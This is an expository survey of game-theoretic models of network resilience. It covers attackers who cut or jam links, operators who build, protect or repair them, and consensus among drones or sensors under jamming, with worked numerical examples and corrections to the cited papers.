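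A ring on n nodes has n links, as many as a tree plus one replacement link, and a single cut doesn't disconnect it. The operator therefore prefers the ring whenever the attacker would pay for exactly one cut. If the attacker would pay for more cuts, the operator has to weigh the cost of additional links against the cost of an outage. Suppose a network has ten nodes, each link costs 1/30 to build and 1/20 to cut, the attack comes at time 0.3, and the repair takes 0.12. The attacker would pay for two cuts. Surviving them takes fifteen links, five more than the tree and its replacement, at an additional cost of 0.167. The outage costs only 0.12, so the operator does better to accept it.

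Building late makes sense only if the attack comes almost at once. The operator leaves the nodes unconnected until the attacker's one chance has passed, then builds a tree. This loses τ of service but saves c_D, the cost of one replacement link, so it beats cut and repair only when τ is less than c_D.

If the operator would not rebuild from nothing, it has no reason to build late, and the outcome is one of the other four. The network must then deter deep attacks as well, as it did with the six towns. In some narrow cases even the ring is too weak, and the operator has to add a few links across it.

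### Ten drones

Chen and colleagues apply the game to ten drones that relay messages after a disaster knocks out the usual network. A link costs 1/20 to build and 1/8 to cut, and the attack comes at τ = 0.3. The operator's best strategy depends on how long it takes to repair the network.

| Repair time τ_R | What the operator builds | Operator's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | A tree of 9 links | 0.55 | 0 |
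| 0.125 to 0.25 | A ring of 10 links | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | A Harary network of 15 links | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | A tree of 9 links; it loses one and replaces it | 0.5 − τ_R, falling from 0.125 to 0 | τ_R − 0.125, rising from 0.25 to 0.375 |
| Above 0.5 | Nothing | 0 | 1 |

Each threshold up to 0.375 is a multiple of the price of a cut. Below 0.125, one cut costs the attacker more than the outage is worth to it. Between 0.125 and 0.25, the attacker would pay for one cut, which a ring survives, and between 0.25 and 0.375 it would pay for two. Above 0.375 it would pay for three. A network that survives three cuts needs 20 links, which would cost the operator the entire value of the period, so the operator returns to the tree and accepts the cut.

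A deep attack on that tree would leave the attacker worse off than a single cut. With a repair time of 0.42, for example, the operator would rebuild up to five links, so the attacker would have to cut six, at a cost of 0.75, to gain 0.7. A single cut nets it 0.42 − 0.125 = 0.295.

The text of both papers describes the network at a repair time of 0.2 as a tree, which contradicts their general result. An attacker facing a tree would gain 0.2 − 0.125 = 0.075 from one cut, and the operator would end up with 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a ring.

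The ability to repair is valuable even though, in the first three rows, the operator never uses it. Without it, the attacker would gain 0.7 from disconnecting the network and would make up to five cuts to do so. A network that survives five cuts needs 30 links, which cost 1.5. A tree that lasted only until the attack would provide 0.3 of service at a cost of 0.45. The operator would therefore build nothing. With a repair time of 0.12, it can run the simplest possible network and keep 0.55.

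While the operator is deterring shallow attacks, only the ratio of repair time to the price of a cut matters, so repairing twice as fast has the same effect on the attacker as making every link twice as expensive to cut.

### Paying for speed

So far, fast repair has had no cost in the model. In practice it requires spare parts, crews on call and equipment in the right places, so Chen and colleagues subtract a cost that rises as the repair time falls. In the drone example this cost is (1 − τ_R)⁴, so instant repair would cost as much as the whole period's service is worth.

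Within each row of the table where the attacker stays away, faster repair gains the operator nothing, so it should be only just fast enough to stay in that row. That leaves a few repair times to compare:

- Just under 0.125, the tree earns 0.55 and the repair capacity costs 0.586, for a net loss of 0.036.
- Just under 0.25, the ring earns 0.5 and the capacity costs 0.316, for a net gain of 0.184.
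- Just under 0.375, the 15 links earn 0.25 and the capacity costs 0.153, for a net gain of 0.097.

Accepting the cut and repairing it gives a negative net payoff at every repair time between 0.375 and 0.5. The best plan is therefore a ring with a repair time slightly below 0.25, which gives a net payoff of about 0.18. At exactly 0.25, the attacker breaks even by cutting two links of the ring, and under the tie rule it then cuts them.

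The cost curve is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact height. Cutting the repair time from 0.25 to 0.125 saves the operator one link, worth 0.05, but adds 0.27 to the cost of repair. Faster repair would have to cost less than a fifth as much before the operator preferred the tree.

### Choosing the moment

The attacker may also be able to choose the attack time τ. This choice affects its payoff under late building and cut for good, but not under deterrence or cut and repair.

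With late building, the attacker never cuts anything but gains for as long as the threat of an attack keeps the operator from building. The attacker therefore wants τ to be as late as possible, but the operator waits only if three conditions hold: τ must be below c_D, or a tree with one repair is better; τ + τ_R must be small enough that waiting beats deterrence; and enough time must remain to make a new tree worthwhile. Each condition sets a limit on τ, and the threat can last only until the earliest of them, although the published lemma uses the latest. If links cost 1/20 both to build and to cut and the repair takes 0.2, the limits for the ten drones are 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35, so the threat can last only until 0.05.

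In the case of cut for good, the published condition on the attack time is τ ≥ (1 − τ_R) / ((n − 1)c_D). This looks like a misprint. Since (n − 1)c_D is less than 1, the right-hand side is always greater than 1 − τ_R, and the repair would come after the period had ended. The condition should say that the operator is unwilling to rebuild the whole network, 1 − τ − τ_R ≤ (n − 1)c_D, which rearranges to

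τ ≥ 1 − τ_R − (n − 1)c_D.

The attack also has to pay for itself, so r + 1 cuts must cost no more than 1 − τ.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacker should strike as early as these conditions allow, because it keeps everything from τ onwards. But an early attack also needs more cuts, since the operator has more time left to recover and will rebuild more links. Suppose the attacker wants j cuts to be enough. The earliest moment at which they are is when the time left after the repair is exactly j·c_D, because the operator then only breaks even by rebuilding j links and doesn't bother. The time left after the attack is τ_R + j·c_D, so the attacker nets

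τ_R + j(c_D − c_A).

If a cut costs less than a link, the attacker should strike early and cut every link. If a cut costs more than a link, the attacker should wait until a single cut is enough. For example, suppose there are ten nodes, each link costs 1/30 and repair takes 0.2. An attacker that pays 1/60 per cut does best by cutting all nine links of the tree at τ = 0.5, for a net gain of 0.35. An attacker that pays 1/20 per cut does best by waiting until about 0.77 and cutting one link, for a net gain of 0.18. Cutting all nine links at 0.5 would gain it only 0.05.

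Chen and colleagues also let the operator choose both its network and its repair time for each attack time τ. Each link costs 1/30, each cut costs 1/20, and the cost curve for repair speed is the same as before. For attacks around the middle of the period, the operator builds a tree, loses a link and repairs it after 0.37 time units. In this range, the operator's net payoff is 0.139 and the attacker's is 0.32, regardless of τ.

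If the attack comes later, the operator has already had more service and can save less by repairing. At some point it does better not to repair, and the attacker's payoff jumps because a single cut now interrupts service for all the remaining time. Chen and colleagues put this point at τ = 0.515, where the attacker earns 0.435, but their formulas give a slightly earlier one. Without repair the operator nets τ − 0.3 − τ⁴, which overtakes 0.139 at about τ = 0.503, and the attacker then earns about 0.447. Either way, the attacker does best to strike as soon as the operator would no longer repair, because waiting longer shortens the interruption.

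The term τ⁴ is the cost of a repair capacity that the operator never uses. If an operator that planned no repair could avoid this cost, it would give up sooner, at about 0.44, and the attacker would earn about 0.51. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows when the attack will come before it chooses its repair speed, which few operators could know.

Chen and colleagues set the price of a link at 1/30 and find the same outcome whenever a cut costs 1 to 2.2 times as much. Above 2.2 times, it becomes worthwhile for the operator to buy much faster repair, and the attacker's payoff falls sharply.

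### Links the attacker cannot cut

Some links may be safe from attack, for example because they run through guarded ground. To design a network with such secure links, Chen and colleagues use contraction, which merges any two nodes joined by a secure link into one. The attacker cannot separate the two original nodes, so the operator only has to connect the nodes that remain after merging.

A network of four nodes that must stay connected after any two cuts needs all six possible links if the attacker can cut any link. If the links from node 1 to nodes 2 and 3 are secure, the attacker cannot separate these three nodes, so they can be treated as one. Node 4 still needs three links, one to each of the others, but the link between nodes 2 and 3 is unnecessary, so five links are enough.

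If the secure links connect all the nodes, a tree of those links withstands any attack, and repair speed no longer matters. Chen and colleagues say such a tree is possible whenever every node can have at least one secure link, but that condition isn't sufficient, because ten nodes could each have one and still form five separate pairs.

An operator may be able to pay more for links that an attacker cannot cut. *Optimal design and defense of networks under link attacks* (Bravard, Charroin and Touati, 2016) works out when these protected links are worth the price in a game without repair. If a network has n nodes and p protected links that form no loops, merging the nodes joined by protected links leaves n − p groups. When there is more than one group, each needs at least k + 1 ordinary links to other groups for the network to stay connected after any k cuts. Each ordinary link joins two groups,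 so the operator needs at least (n − p)(k + 1)/2 of them, rounded up. If p = n − 1, the protected links form a tree that connects every node, and the operator needs no ordinary links.

With ten nodes and two cuts, the number of ordinary links needed falls from 15 with no protected links to 12 with two, 9 with four and 3 with eight. The first eight protected links therefore save an average of 1.5 ordinary links each. The ninth saves three because it completes a tree of protected links, so partial protection is never the cheapest plan here. If a protected link costs less than 5/3 as much as an ordinary one, the cheapest plan is to protect a whole tree. If a protected link costs more than that, the cheapest plan is to protect nothing and build the 15-link Harary network.

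As an exception, a mixture of protected and ordinary links can be cheapest when the number of link ends needed is odd. To stay connected after any two cuts, nine nodes need three ordinary links each, which makes 27 link ends and therefore 14 links after rounding up. Protecting one link effectively merges two nodes, and the resulting eight nodes need only 12 ordinary links. The protected link therefore replaces two ordinary ones and is worth buying at up to twice the ordinary price, though below 12/7 of that price a tree made entirely of protected links is cheaper still. Bravard and colleagues also find that a mixture can be best when the operator can protect only a limited number of links.

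An attack on a protected link may succeed, with probability π. If π is less than the cost of an attack, the attacker does not attack protected links, and the optimal design is the same as when protection is perfect. If protection is less reliable than that, other designs can become optimal, including a ring made entirely of protected links. If it is very unreliable, the operator should use ordinary links instead.

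Protected links can also replace fast repair. In the drone example where repair capacity has a cost, the ring and its repair capacity together cost 0.82. Nine protected links would keep the drones connected without any repair capacity, and would cost less in total if each cost less than 0.09, about 1.8 times the cost of an ordinary link.

Parts of a network may face different threats. In *Optimal Secure Multi-Layer IoT Network Design*, Chen, Touati and Zhu (2017) consider a group of drones and a larger group of ground soldiers, where the drones must stay connected through more link cuts than the soldiers. Protected links should go to the drones first. When protection is cheap, the operator protects a tree of links connecting everyone, and when it is expensive, the operator uses only ordinary links. At intermediate costs, it can be best to protect a tree connecting the drones, treat them as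 one merged node, and connect the soldiers to it with a Harary network.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The results above assume that every link costs the same. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average cost if prices differ, or the highest cost if the operator wants to be cautious. An average can be far off, because the cheapest ring through ten real places may have to include some very long links.

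Unequal prices also make it hard to find the cheapest network that survives a cut. According to *Better-than-3 Approximation for 2ECSS Using the Primal-Dual Method* (Danciu and Ibrahimpur, 2026), no known fast method always finds a network that survives any one cut for less than twice the lowest possible cost. The ring in the drone example costs 0.5, so an operator that paid double would have nothing left. Roads are an easier case because few of them cross without a junction, and on networks without crossings, fast methods can come as close to the lowest cost as the operator likes.

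For networks that must survive more cuts, the best guarantee is also a cost of at most twice the minimum, but the operator can avoid that factor of two by accepting slightly less protection. For example, the method in *Improved bicriteria approximation for k-edge-connectivity* (2025) can find a network that survives any seven cuts and costs no more than the cheapest network that survives any nine.

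The assumption that service is all or nothing has a larger effect. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Designing Secure Interdependent IoT-Enabled Infrastructure Network* (Chen, Touati and Zhu, 2021) defends it for mission-critical systems such as battlefield networks, which must at minimum be able to reach everyone. But for a power company or a road authority, losing one village is not as bad as losing half the region.

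Suppose the ten drones are judged by the share of their 45 pairs that can still communicate, and the repair takes 0.4. In the all-or-nothing game, the operator builds a tree, loses a link and is left with 0.1. If the tree is a star, with one drone linked to the other nine, cutting a link isolates one drone and interrupts 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20 percent of the service. Over an outage of 0.4, this is worth 0.08 to the attacker, less than the 0.125 that the cut costs, and further cuts do no better. The repair would still be worthwhile, since it would restore 0.06 of service for 0.05. The attacker therefore doesn't attack, and the operator keeps 0.55 with the same nine links. (An attacker that could remove nodes would remove the central drone.) Under the all-or-nothing rule, every tree is equally good.

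Some newer models do measure partial service. *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (2026) keeps the order of preparation, attack and response, but scores a group of hospitals by the total service lost over time, how quickly and fully they recover, and how much they can still do during the attack. Its results favour combining shared backup capacity, particularly in cities, with stronger IT systems at every hospital.

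Both sides in the game also fully know each other's costs and the timing. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator without this knowledge could plan with averages, then choose its repair after seeing the actual damage. Its first network may then be the wrong one, particularly if it has misjudged what the attacker is willing to pay.

Finally, the attacker strikes only once, which makes cut and repair look better than it is. With a repair time of 0.4, the drone operator ends up with 0.1 if it builds a tree and with nothing if it builds a network of 20 links, which would deter the attacker. Now suppose the links last for two periods and the attacker returns in the second. The 20 links still cost 1 in total, so the operator ends up with 2 − 1 = 1, provided that it replaces any link the attacker cuts. With the tree, it pays 0.45 at the start and loses another 0.45 in each period, 0.4 in service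 and 0.05 for the replacement link, so it ends up with 0.65 and the 20 links become the better choice. In the jamming game of Nugraha and colleagues, the attacker attacks repeatedly.

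## Repeated jamming and recovery with limited energy

In the jamming game of Nugraha and colleagues, the attacker uses energy for as long as it jams links, and the operator uses energy for as long as it sends stronger signals. The game builds on the three-stage game of Chen and colleagues, but the network already exists at the start, and each side chooses how long to act as well as how many links to act on.

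### One round of jamming

Every link works at the start of a round. After a fixed wait γ_A, the attacker may jam m links for a time δ_A of its choosing. The operator needs time γ_D to react and can then restore r of the jammed links for a time δ_D. When the jamming stops, all links work again and the next round begins. If the attacker doesn't jam, the round ends after γ_A + γ_D.

To score the network at each moment, Nugraha and colleagues extend edge connectivity to disconnected networks. Their generalised edge connectivity, λ̂, equals the ordinary edge connectivity when the network is connected. Otherwise it is minus the number of links needed to reconnect the network. That number is one less than the number of components. The six-town network scores 2. With both crossings jammed it scores −1, and with all eight links jammed it scores −5. The score is never 0, so the link that rejoins the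 last two components raises it by at least 2.

Their example network is the square with one diagonal from the hidden-tree game, which has four nodes and five links. The table gives λ̂(m, r), the score when the attacker jams the m links whose loss does the most damage and the operator restores the r links that help most. The last column gives the attacker's net gain per unit of time if the operator restores nothing and each jammed link reduces that gain by 0.3.

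| Links jammed | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | | | | | | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | | | | | −1.3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | | | | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | | | 0.1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | | 0.8 |
| 5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

(The published matrix has 1 for five jammed and four restored links. It should be 2, because the operator can restore the outer square, which survives any one cut.)

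With β_A for the cost of jamming one link per unit of time and β_D for the cost of restoring one, the payoffs are

U_A = −λ̂(m, 0)(δ_A − δ_D) − λ̂(m, r)δ_D − β_A m δ_A

U_D = λ̂(m, 0)(δ_A − δ_D) + λ̂(m, r)δ_D − β_D r δ_D

The first term in each payoff covers the time when the operator is not restoring anything, and the second covers the time when it is. Both payoffs count only the time when the attacker is jamming, so both sides score 0 in a round without an attack.

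### The energy budget

Each side starts with a store of energy κ and recharges at a rate ρ. By time t, the attacker's spending over all rounds so far must satisfy

β_A(m₁δ₁ + m₂δ₂ + …) ≤ κ_A + ρ_A t,

and the operator has a budget of the same form. Recharging is slower than the drain from a single link, so the attacker can't jam even one link forever. If it has energy E when it starts jamming m links, it can continue for

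Δ_A(m) = E / (β_A m − ρ_A).

In the four-node network, the attacker gains 1.5 per unit of time by jamming all five links and only 0.4 by jamming two, but jamming all five drains energy 2.5 times as fast. Suppose the attacker has 0.5 units of energy stored and recharges at 0.1 per unit of time. It can jam two links for 1 unit of time, gaining 0.4, or all five for 0.36 units, gaining 0.54, so the shorter attack on all five is better. If the attacker recharged faster than about 0.27, the two-link attack would be better, because recharging would replace much of the energy it uses.

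Other models limit the attacker in similar ways. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) caps the total time during which any link is down at a fixed amount plus a fixed share of the time elapsed, on the grounds that attackers have finite energy, but it has no energy variable. The budget above implies a cap of the same kind, κ_A/β_A + (ρ_A/β_A)t. In *Harvest and Jam* (2025), the attacker stores harvested energy, such as solar power, in a battery with a maximum capacity, so it can't save indefinitely for one long attack. An attacker whose budget grows without limit can.

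### Four possible outcomes

The operator moves last. Restoring r links changes its payoff, per unit of time, by

φ = λ̂(m, r) − λ̂(m, 0) − β_D r.

If φ is negative for every r, the operator does nothing. Otherwise it restores links until the jamming stops or its energy runs out. Suppose restoring a link in the four-node network has a cost of 1.5. The operator would then respond to an attack on two links, because restoring one link raises the score by 2. It would not respond to an attack on all five, because restoring three links raises the score by only 4, at a total cost of 4.5. As in the three-stage game, the attacker can do so much damage that the operator is better off not repairing it.

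The attacker's payoff is piecewise linear in time, changing when the operator restores the links and again when the operator's energy runs out. The attacker therefore does best to stop either just before the operator reacts or when its own energy is gone. This leaves four candidates. Here g(m) = −λ̂(m, 0) − β_A m is the attacker's gain per unit of time while the operator restores nothing, and ξ = min(Δ_D(r), Δ_A(m) − γ_D) is how long the operator keeps links restored.

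| Outcome | Attacker | Operator | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Does nothing | Does nothing | 0 |
| Attack without recovery | Jams until its energy runs out | Finds recovery too expensive | g(m)Δ_A(m) |
| Attack that stops in time | Jams for γ_D, then stops | Has no chance to respond | g(m)γ_D |
| Attack met by recovery | Jams until its energy runs out | Restores r links for a time ξ | g(m)Δ_A(m) − [λ̂(m, r) − λ̂(m, 0)]ξ |

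Theorem 3.4 identifies the subgame perfect equilibrium. Let U_run be the most the attacker could earn by jamming until its energy ran out if the operator never responded. Let U_safe be the most it could earn that way from attacks that the operator would choose not to answer. Let U_stop and U_met be its best payoffs in the last two rows of the table. Then:

- If U_run < 0, there is no attack.
- If U_run ≥ 0 and the operator would not answer the attack that earns U_run, that attack takes place without recovery.
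- If the operator would answer it, the attacker compares U_safe, U_stop and U_met. It makes an attack without recovery if U_safe is the largest, stops in time if U_stop is the largest, and jams through the recovery if U_met is at least as large as the other two.

The first condition needs only U_run because recovery can never help the attacker, and because U_run and U_stop always have the same sign.

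With two nodes and one link, the rule becomes a short formula. The attacker jams the link only if β_A is at most 1, and the operator restores it only if β_D is at most 2. When both conditions hold, the attacker jams through the recovery if

β_A ≤ 1 − 2ξ / (Δ_A − γ_D)

and otherwise stops in time. Suppose jamming costs 0.4, the attacker has energy for 1.3 units of time and the operator reacts after 0.3. Stopping at that point earns the attacker 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Jamming for the full 1.3 would earn 0.78 without a response, and each unit of time that the operator holds the link takes 2 away. If the operator can hold it for more than 0.3, the attacker does better to stop. The operator therefore doesn't have to match the attacker's endurance. Enough energy for 30 percent of the remaining time is sufficient.

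### When jamming pays

The attacker always takes a loss if the network stays connected, since λ̂ stays positive. To gain anything, it has to create enough extra components to outweigh the penalty for jamming, so β_A must be at most the largest number of extra components per jammed link. This threshold is 1 divided by the network strength, the same as in the hidden-tree game of Gueye and colleagues. It is 3/5 for the four-node network and 5/8 for the six towns. Nugraha and colleagues prove a general limit of 1, which equals this threshold exactly when the network has a bridge, and find lower limits in their simulations of the four-node network.

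Below the threshold, the attacker always attacks, however much energy the operator has, because it can stop before the operator reacts. In the three-stage game, the attacker's payoff includes a fixed deduction for each cut, so a fast enough repair leaves the attacker worse off than if it had not attacked. Here the deduction is proportional to the attack's length, so a shorter attack reduces both the deduction and the gain.

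### Agreement under attack

Nugraha and colleagues apply the game to consensus, in which agents such as drones or sensors try to agree on a value without a central controller. Each agent keeps moving its value towards those of its neighbours, at a speed equal to the sum of the differences:

dx_i/dt = Σ (x_j − x_i), summed over the neighbours j of agent i.

In a connected network, all the values converge. Jamming slows convergence but never pushes the values further apart than they were at the start of the attack.

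A simulation of the four-node network used β_A = 0.4, β_D = 0.6, an attacker's wait of 0.1 and an operator's delay of 0.3, and measured how long all the values took to come within 0.5 of each other. The operator had an energy store of 1 and recharged it at a rate of 0.1.

| Attacker's store | Attacker's recharge rate | Time to approximate consensus |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming | No jamming | 1.04 |
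| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 0.39 | About 4 |

With the small store, the attacker jams all five links for 0.3 units of time and stops as the operator is about to respond. After that, it has only enough energy for short bursts. The operator never restores a link, and its energy accumulates unused. Jamming all five links uses 2 units of energy per unit of time and freezes every value, so the delay should roughly equal the total jamming time that the attacker's energy allows. That time is (0.5 + 0.3 × 1.54)/2 = 0.48, close to the observed delay of 0.5.

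With the large store, the attacker can keep its first attack going for 3.1 units of time. Because it attacks all the links, the operator has to restore three of them to reconnect the network. This helps the attacker by using up the operator's energy faster, in only about 0.6 units of time. The attacker nets about 0.7 by jamming through this recovery, compared with 0.3 if it stops before the recovery.

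More energy would hardly help the operator. With a store of 1.2 instead of 1, the operator could hold the links long enough to make the attacker stop after 0.3 units of time. But the attacker would then jam for 0.3 out of every 0.4 units, and by the same formulas consensus would still take about 4. Reacting faster would help more. With half the delay and enough energy to make the attacker stop each time, consensus would take about 2.5.

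Nugraha and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the time to consensus. Every round begins with an undisturbed wait of γ_A, during which the spread of values shrinks by at least some fixed proportion p. If k such waits are enough to bring the values within the target distance, the time is at most

[β_A(γ_A + γ_D)k + κ_A] / (β_A − ρ_A).

The formula depends on the operator only through its delay. The limit is also very loose. A starting spread of 4 between the two unlinked nodes reproduces the time of 1.04 without jamming. With that spread, p is about 0.08 and k is 25, and the limit is 10 without jamming, 45 for the small store and 900 for the large one.

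In another pair of simulations, four agents in a row took longer to reach consensus than four agents that were all linked to each other. Jamming costs the attacker 0.4 per link. To isolate every agent in the row, the attacker jams three links, for a net gain of 1.8 per unit of time. In the fully linked network, the attacker has to jam six links for a net gain of only 0.6, and stops before the operator can respond. Part of the difference in consensus time is unrelated to jamming. Even without attacks, the differences between agents that take longest to fade do so almost seven times as fast in the fully linked network.

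### Planning several steps ahead

In the 2020 game, each side cares only about the current round and never saves energy on purpose. *A Rolling Horizon Game Considering Network Effect in Cluster Forming* (Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2023) lets both sides look further ahead. At each time step, the attacker jams and the operator responds. Both sides work out their best play for the next h steps (the horizon), carry out the first T steps (the game period), and then plan again from the new situation.

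The attacker can also choose strong jamming, which costs more energy per link but which the operator can't overcome. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the sum over the horizon of

a·z − b·c.

Here z is the sum of the squared differences between the values of all pairs of agents. The agent-group index c is the sum of the squared sizes of the groups minus the square of the number of agents, which equals minus twice the number of pairs that can no longer communicate. The weights a and b set how much each part counts. Jamming the two crossings between the six towns gives 9 + 9 − 36 = −18, and cutting off town A gives 25 + 1 − 36 = −10. More groups don't always mean more damage. Seven agents in groups of five, one and one have an index of −22, while the same seven in groups of four and three have an index of −24.

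Unlike in the earlier game, the attacker may now recharge fast enough to keep some links down forever. The agents can then split into clusters, groups that settle on different values. Agents can reach consensus even if the network is sometimes disconnected, as long as the links that work at some point during each time interval of a fixed length together connect all the agents. To prevent consensus, the attacker therefore has to keep the same agents apart permanently.

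This takes at least λ jammed links at every step, where λ is the edge connectivity of the original network. The attacker's initial energy eventually runs out, so its recharge rate has to cover the energy needed to jam λ links per step. If the players care only about the agents' values (b = 0), the recharge rate has to cover strong jamming of λ links per step. Normal jamming isn't enough then, because an operator that restores nothing accumulates energy until it has enough to respond, and it then reconnects the agents whose values are furthest apart. This happens however slowly the operator recharges, although it may take a long time. Suppose an operator in the six-town network recharges at 0.3 per step, uses 1 unit of energy per restored link, plans two steps ahead and updates its plan at every step. Nugraha and colleagues' formula guarantees only that once in every 54 steps, either the operator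 will restore a link or the attacker will not use normal jamming.

An attacker with enough energy to jam every link strongly at every step will prevent consensus. In one example between these two limits, three agents form a triangle and a fourth, agent 1, connects to it by a single link. The operator can undo any normal jamming. The attacker can strongly jam agent 1's link permanently if it recharges at least as fast as this uses energy, but the agents still reached consensus when it recharged at 1 or 1.1 times that rate. At 1.2 times, they had not quite reached it after 20 steps, with z down from 1,875 to 1.3. At twice the rate, z was still 1,354. Cutting off agent 1 probably preserved very little disagreement because it started at −5, close to the average of the other three. The attacker gained more by targeting the agents with extreme values, which each have two links.

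The starting values mattered in a network of ten agents too. When three agents connected to the rest by a single link had similar values, far from everyone else's, the attacker jammed that link and isolated them. When the values were spread evenly, the same attacker with the same energy failed to prevent consensus.

Whether the agents reach consensus also depends on the attacker's aims. With four agents in a row, an attacker that gave most weight to the grouping (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) broke the network into more pieces more often, but the agents still reached consensus. One that gave most weight to the values (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) kept a single link down the whole time and prevented consensus. The outcome changed between a = 0.4 and a = 0.5. An attacker that tries to cause the most disruption at each moment may therefore do less lasting damage.

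When b = 0, the number of clusters is also limited. It can't exceed the number of components the attacker can create with the links it has enough energy to jam strongly at every step. With three such links, the attacker can split the six towns into at most two clusters, because breaking that network into three components takes four. Among five agents that are all linked to each other, the attacker needs to jam four links for two clusters, seven for three, nine for four and all ten for five.

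### How far ahead is far enough

To test the value of planning further ahead, Nugraha and colleagues simulated three agents with up to 1,000 random sets of starting values. Strong jamming used twice as much energy as normal jamming, and both sides had the same planning horizon and game period. With the agents in a row, an attacker that planned two steps ahead did much better than one that planned one step ahead, but a third step added almost nothing on average. It helped in some cases where two agents started close together. In one of these, the attacker that planned three steps ahead jammed one link at the start instead of two, saved the energy for later, and had a payoff of 43.45 instead of 37.92 after 20 steps. When all three agents were linked to each other, planning further ahead made less difference overall, though the third step still helped somewhat.

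This table gives the average number of links that the attacker jammed over 20 steps when the agents were in a row.

| Horizon h | Game period T | Normal jams | Strong jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

The attacker used normal jamming only when it carried out its whole plan before making a new one. Saved energy has no value in the last step of a plan, so the attacker uses what it has. If it plans again before reaching that step, it avoids this mistake. A game period shorter than the horizon therefore gives much of the benefit of a longer horizon and takes less computation. At each step, the attacker can leave a link alone, jam it normally or jam it strongly, and the operator can restore it or not, which makes 6 combinations per link. The six-town network has eight roads, so a single step has about 1.7 million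 combinations.

### When one side sees further

In these simulations both sides plan equally far ahead. In *Cluster Forming of Multiagent Systems in Rolling Horizon Games with Non-uniform Horizons*, Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2023) instead give each side its own planning horizon and game period, and make the operator commit energy to particular links in advance. If the attacker then leaves those links alone or jams them strongly, the operator's energy is wasted. An attacker that plans further ahead and updates more often can predict the operator's plan and avoid it.

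This weakens the earlier protection. When b = 0, the attacker still needs enough energy for strong jamming of λ links if the operator updates its plan at every step, or if the operator's horizon is at least as long as the attacker's and the attacker never updates its plan without the operator also updating. Otherwise, the only proven requirement is that the attacker has enough energy for normal jamming of λ links. If failed recoveries use none of the operator's energy, the requirement no longer depends on the horizons.

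In one simulation, three agents were linked in a row. The attacker gained 1.5 units of energy per step, and jamming a link used 1 unit per step, or 2 for a strong jam, so it couldn't strongly jam even one link permanently. When both sides planned two steps ahead and updated their plans every two steps, the agents reached consensus. When the attacker planned three steps ahead and updated at every step, it kept changing its targets, the operator wasted its energy and the agents split into two clusters. The network and both energy budgets were the same in the two cases.

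Nugraha and colleagues also consider an attacker that jams a whole agent, blocking all its links at once. This attacker only needs to keep one agent isolated to prevent consensus, so extra links no longer increase the energy needed to split the network permanently.

### Hidden and moving attackers

In all these games, both sides know each other's energy and costs, and the operator knows when it is under attack. Some newer models drop these assumptions. In *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* (2026), a drone must decide whether to boost its power without knowing whether the interference on its link comes from a jammer or from a legitimate drone nearby. Either could transmit at low or high power, so the drone can't tell them apart by signal strength alone and may use energy responding to an attack that isn't happening.

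The jammer in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listens for a signal before jamming. To save energy, it changes the signal strength that triggers it, depending on whether it jammed in the previous time slot. The transmitter learns how to respond from the receiver's reports instead of calculating an equilibrium. In the simplest version, these reports indicate only whether the last message was jammed.

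*Approximate Dynamic Programming for Link Reconfiguration to Reduce Malicious Input Controllability* (2026) studies an attacker that corrupts values instead of blocking links. The attacker takes over one sensor at a time, uses it to feed false input into the averaging, and can then move to another sensor within a set number of links. The operator responds by switching on links that make it harder for the false input to steer the network, first in a one-stage game and then over a sequence of moves. Against a jammer, an extra link can only help the agents agree, but here it can also spread false values, so the operator must choose carefully which links to add.

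## Answering each lost link in turn

In the jamming games, every blocked link works again once the jamming stops. If the attacker destroys links instead, the operator has to keep repairing them, and any link it doesn't repair stays broken in the next round.

### The repair race

Suppose the attacker removes a links in each round and the operator then restores r of them, where r is less than a. The attacker should concentrate on a single minimum cut, which has L links, where L is the network's edge connectivity. Just after the attack in round t, the attacker has removed at links in total and the operator has restored r(t − 1), so at − r(t − 1) are missing. The network splits when this number reaches L, which happens in the first round t with

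t ≥ (L − r) / (a − r).

Spreading the cuts around can't speed this up, because a network with fewer than L links missing is always connected.

The 20-link Harary network on ten nodes has L = 4. If the attacker removes two links a round and the operator restores one, the formula gives (4 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 attacks. The first attack leaves two links missing, and the repair reduces that to one. The second attack raises it to three, and the repair reduces it to two. The third attack raises it to four, which disconnects the network. Restoring any of the four links reconnects it, but in the next round the attacker can cut that link again and remove another elsewhere.

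Extra links only delay the split. With 30 links, ten nodes can have an edge connectivity of 6, which postpones the split from round 3 to round 5. Restoring two links a round prevents it, even in the 15-link network, because no more than two links are missing at once. In a long contest, an operator therefore gains more from repairing links as fast as the attacker destroys them than from building spare ones, if real repair times allow it.

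### The Shannon switching game

In this race, the attacker can cut a restored link again, but Claude Shannon invented a game in which the operator can protect links permanently. Each time the attacker deletes a link, the operator makes a surviving link permanent, for example by fortifying it. They continue until every link is either gone or permanent. In Shannon's original game, the operator tries to connect two particular nodes. In the version closest to the earlier models, it has to connect all of them. There are no draws, because either the permanent links connect every node or the attacker has deleted every link between two parts of the network.

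Chvátal and Erdős (1978), in *Biased Positional Games*, credit Alfred Lehman with the solution, which Lehman published in 1964. An operator that moves second wins exactly when the network contains two spanning trees with no link in common. (This is the same as having a network strength of at least 2.)

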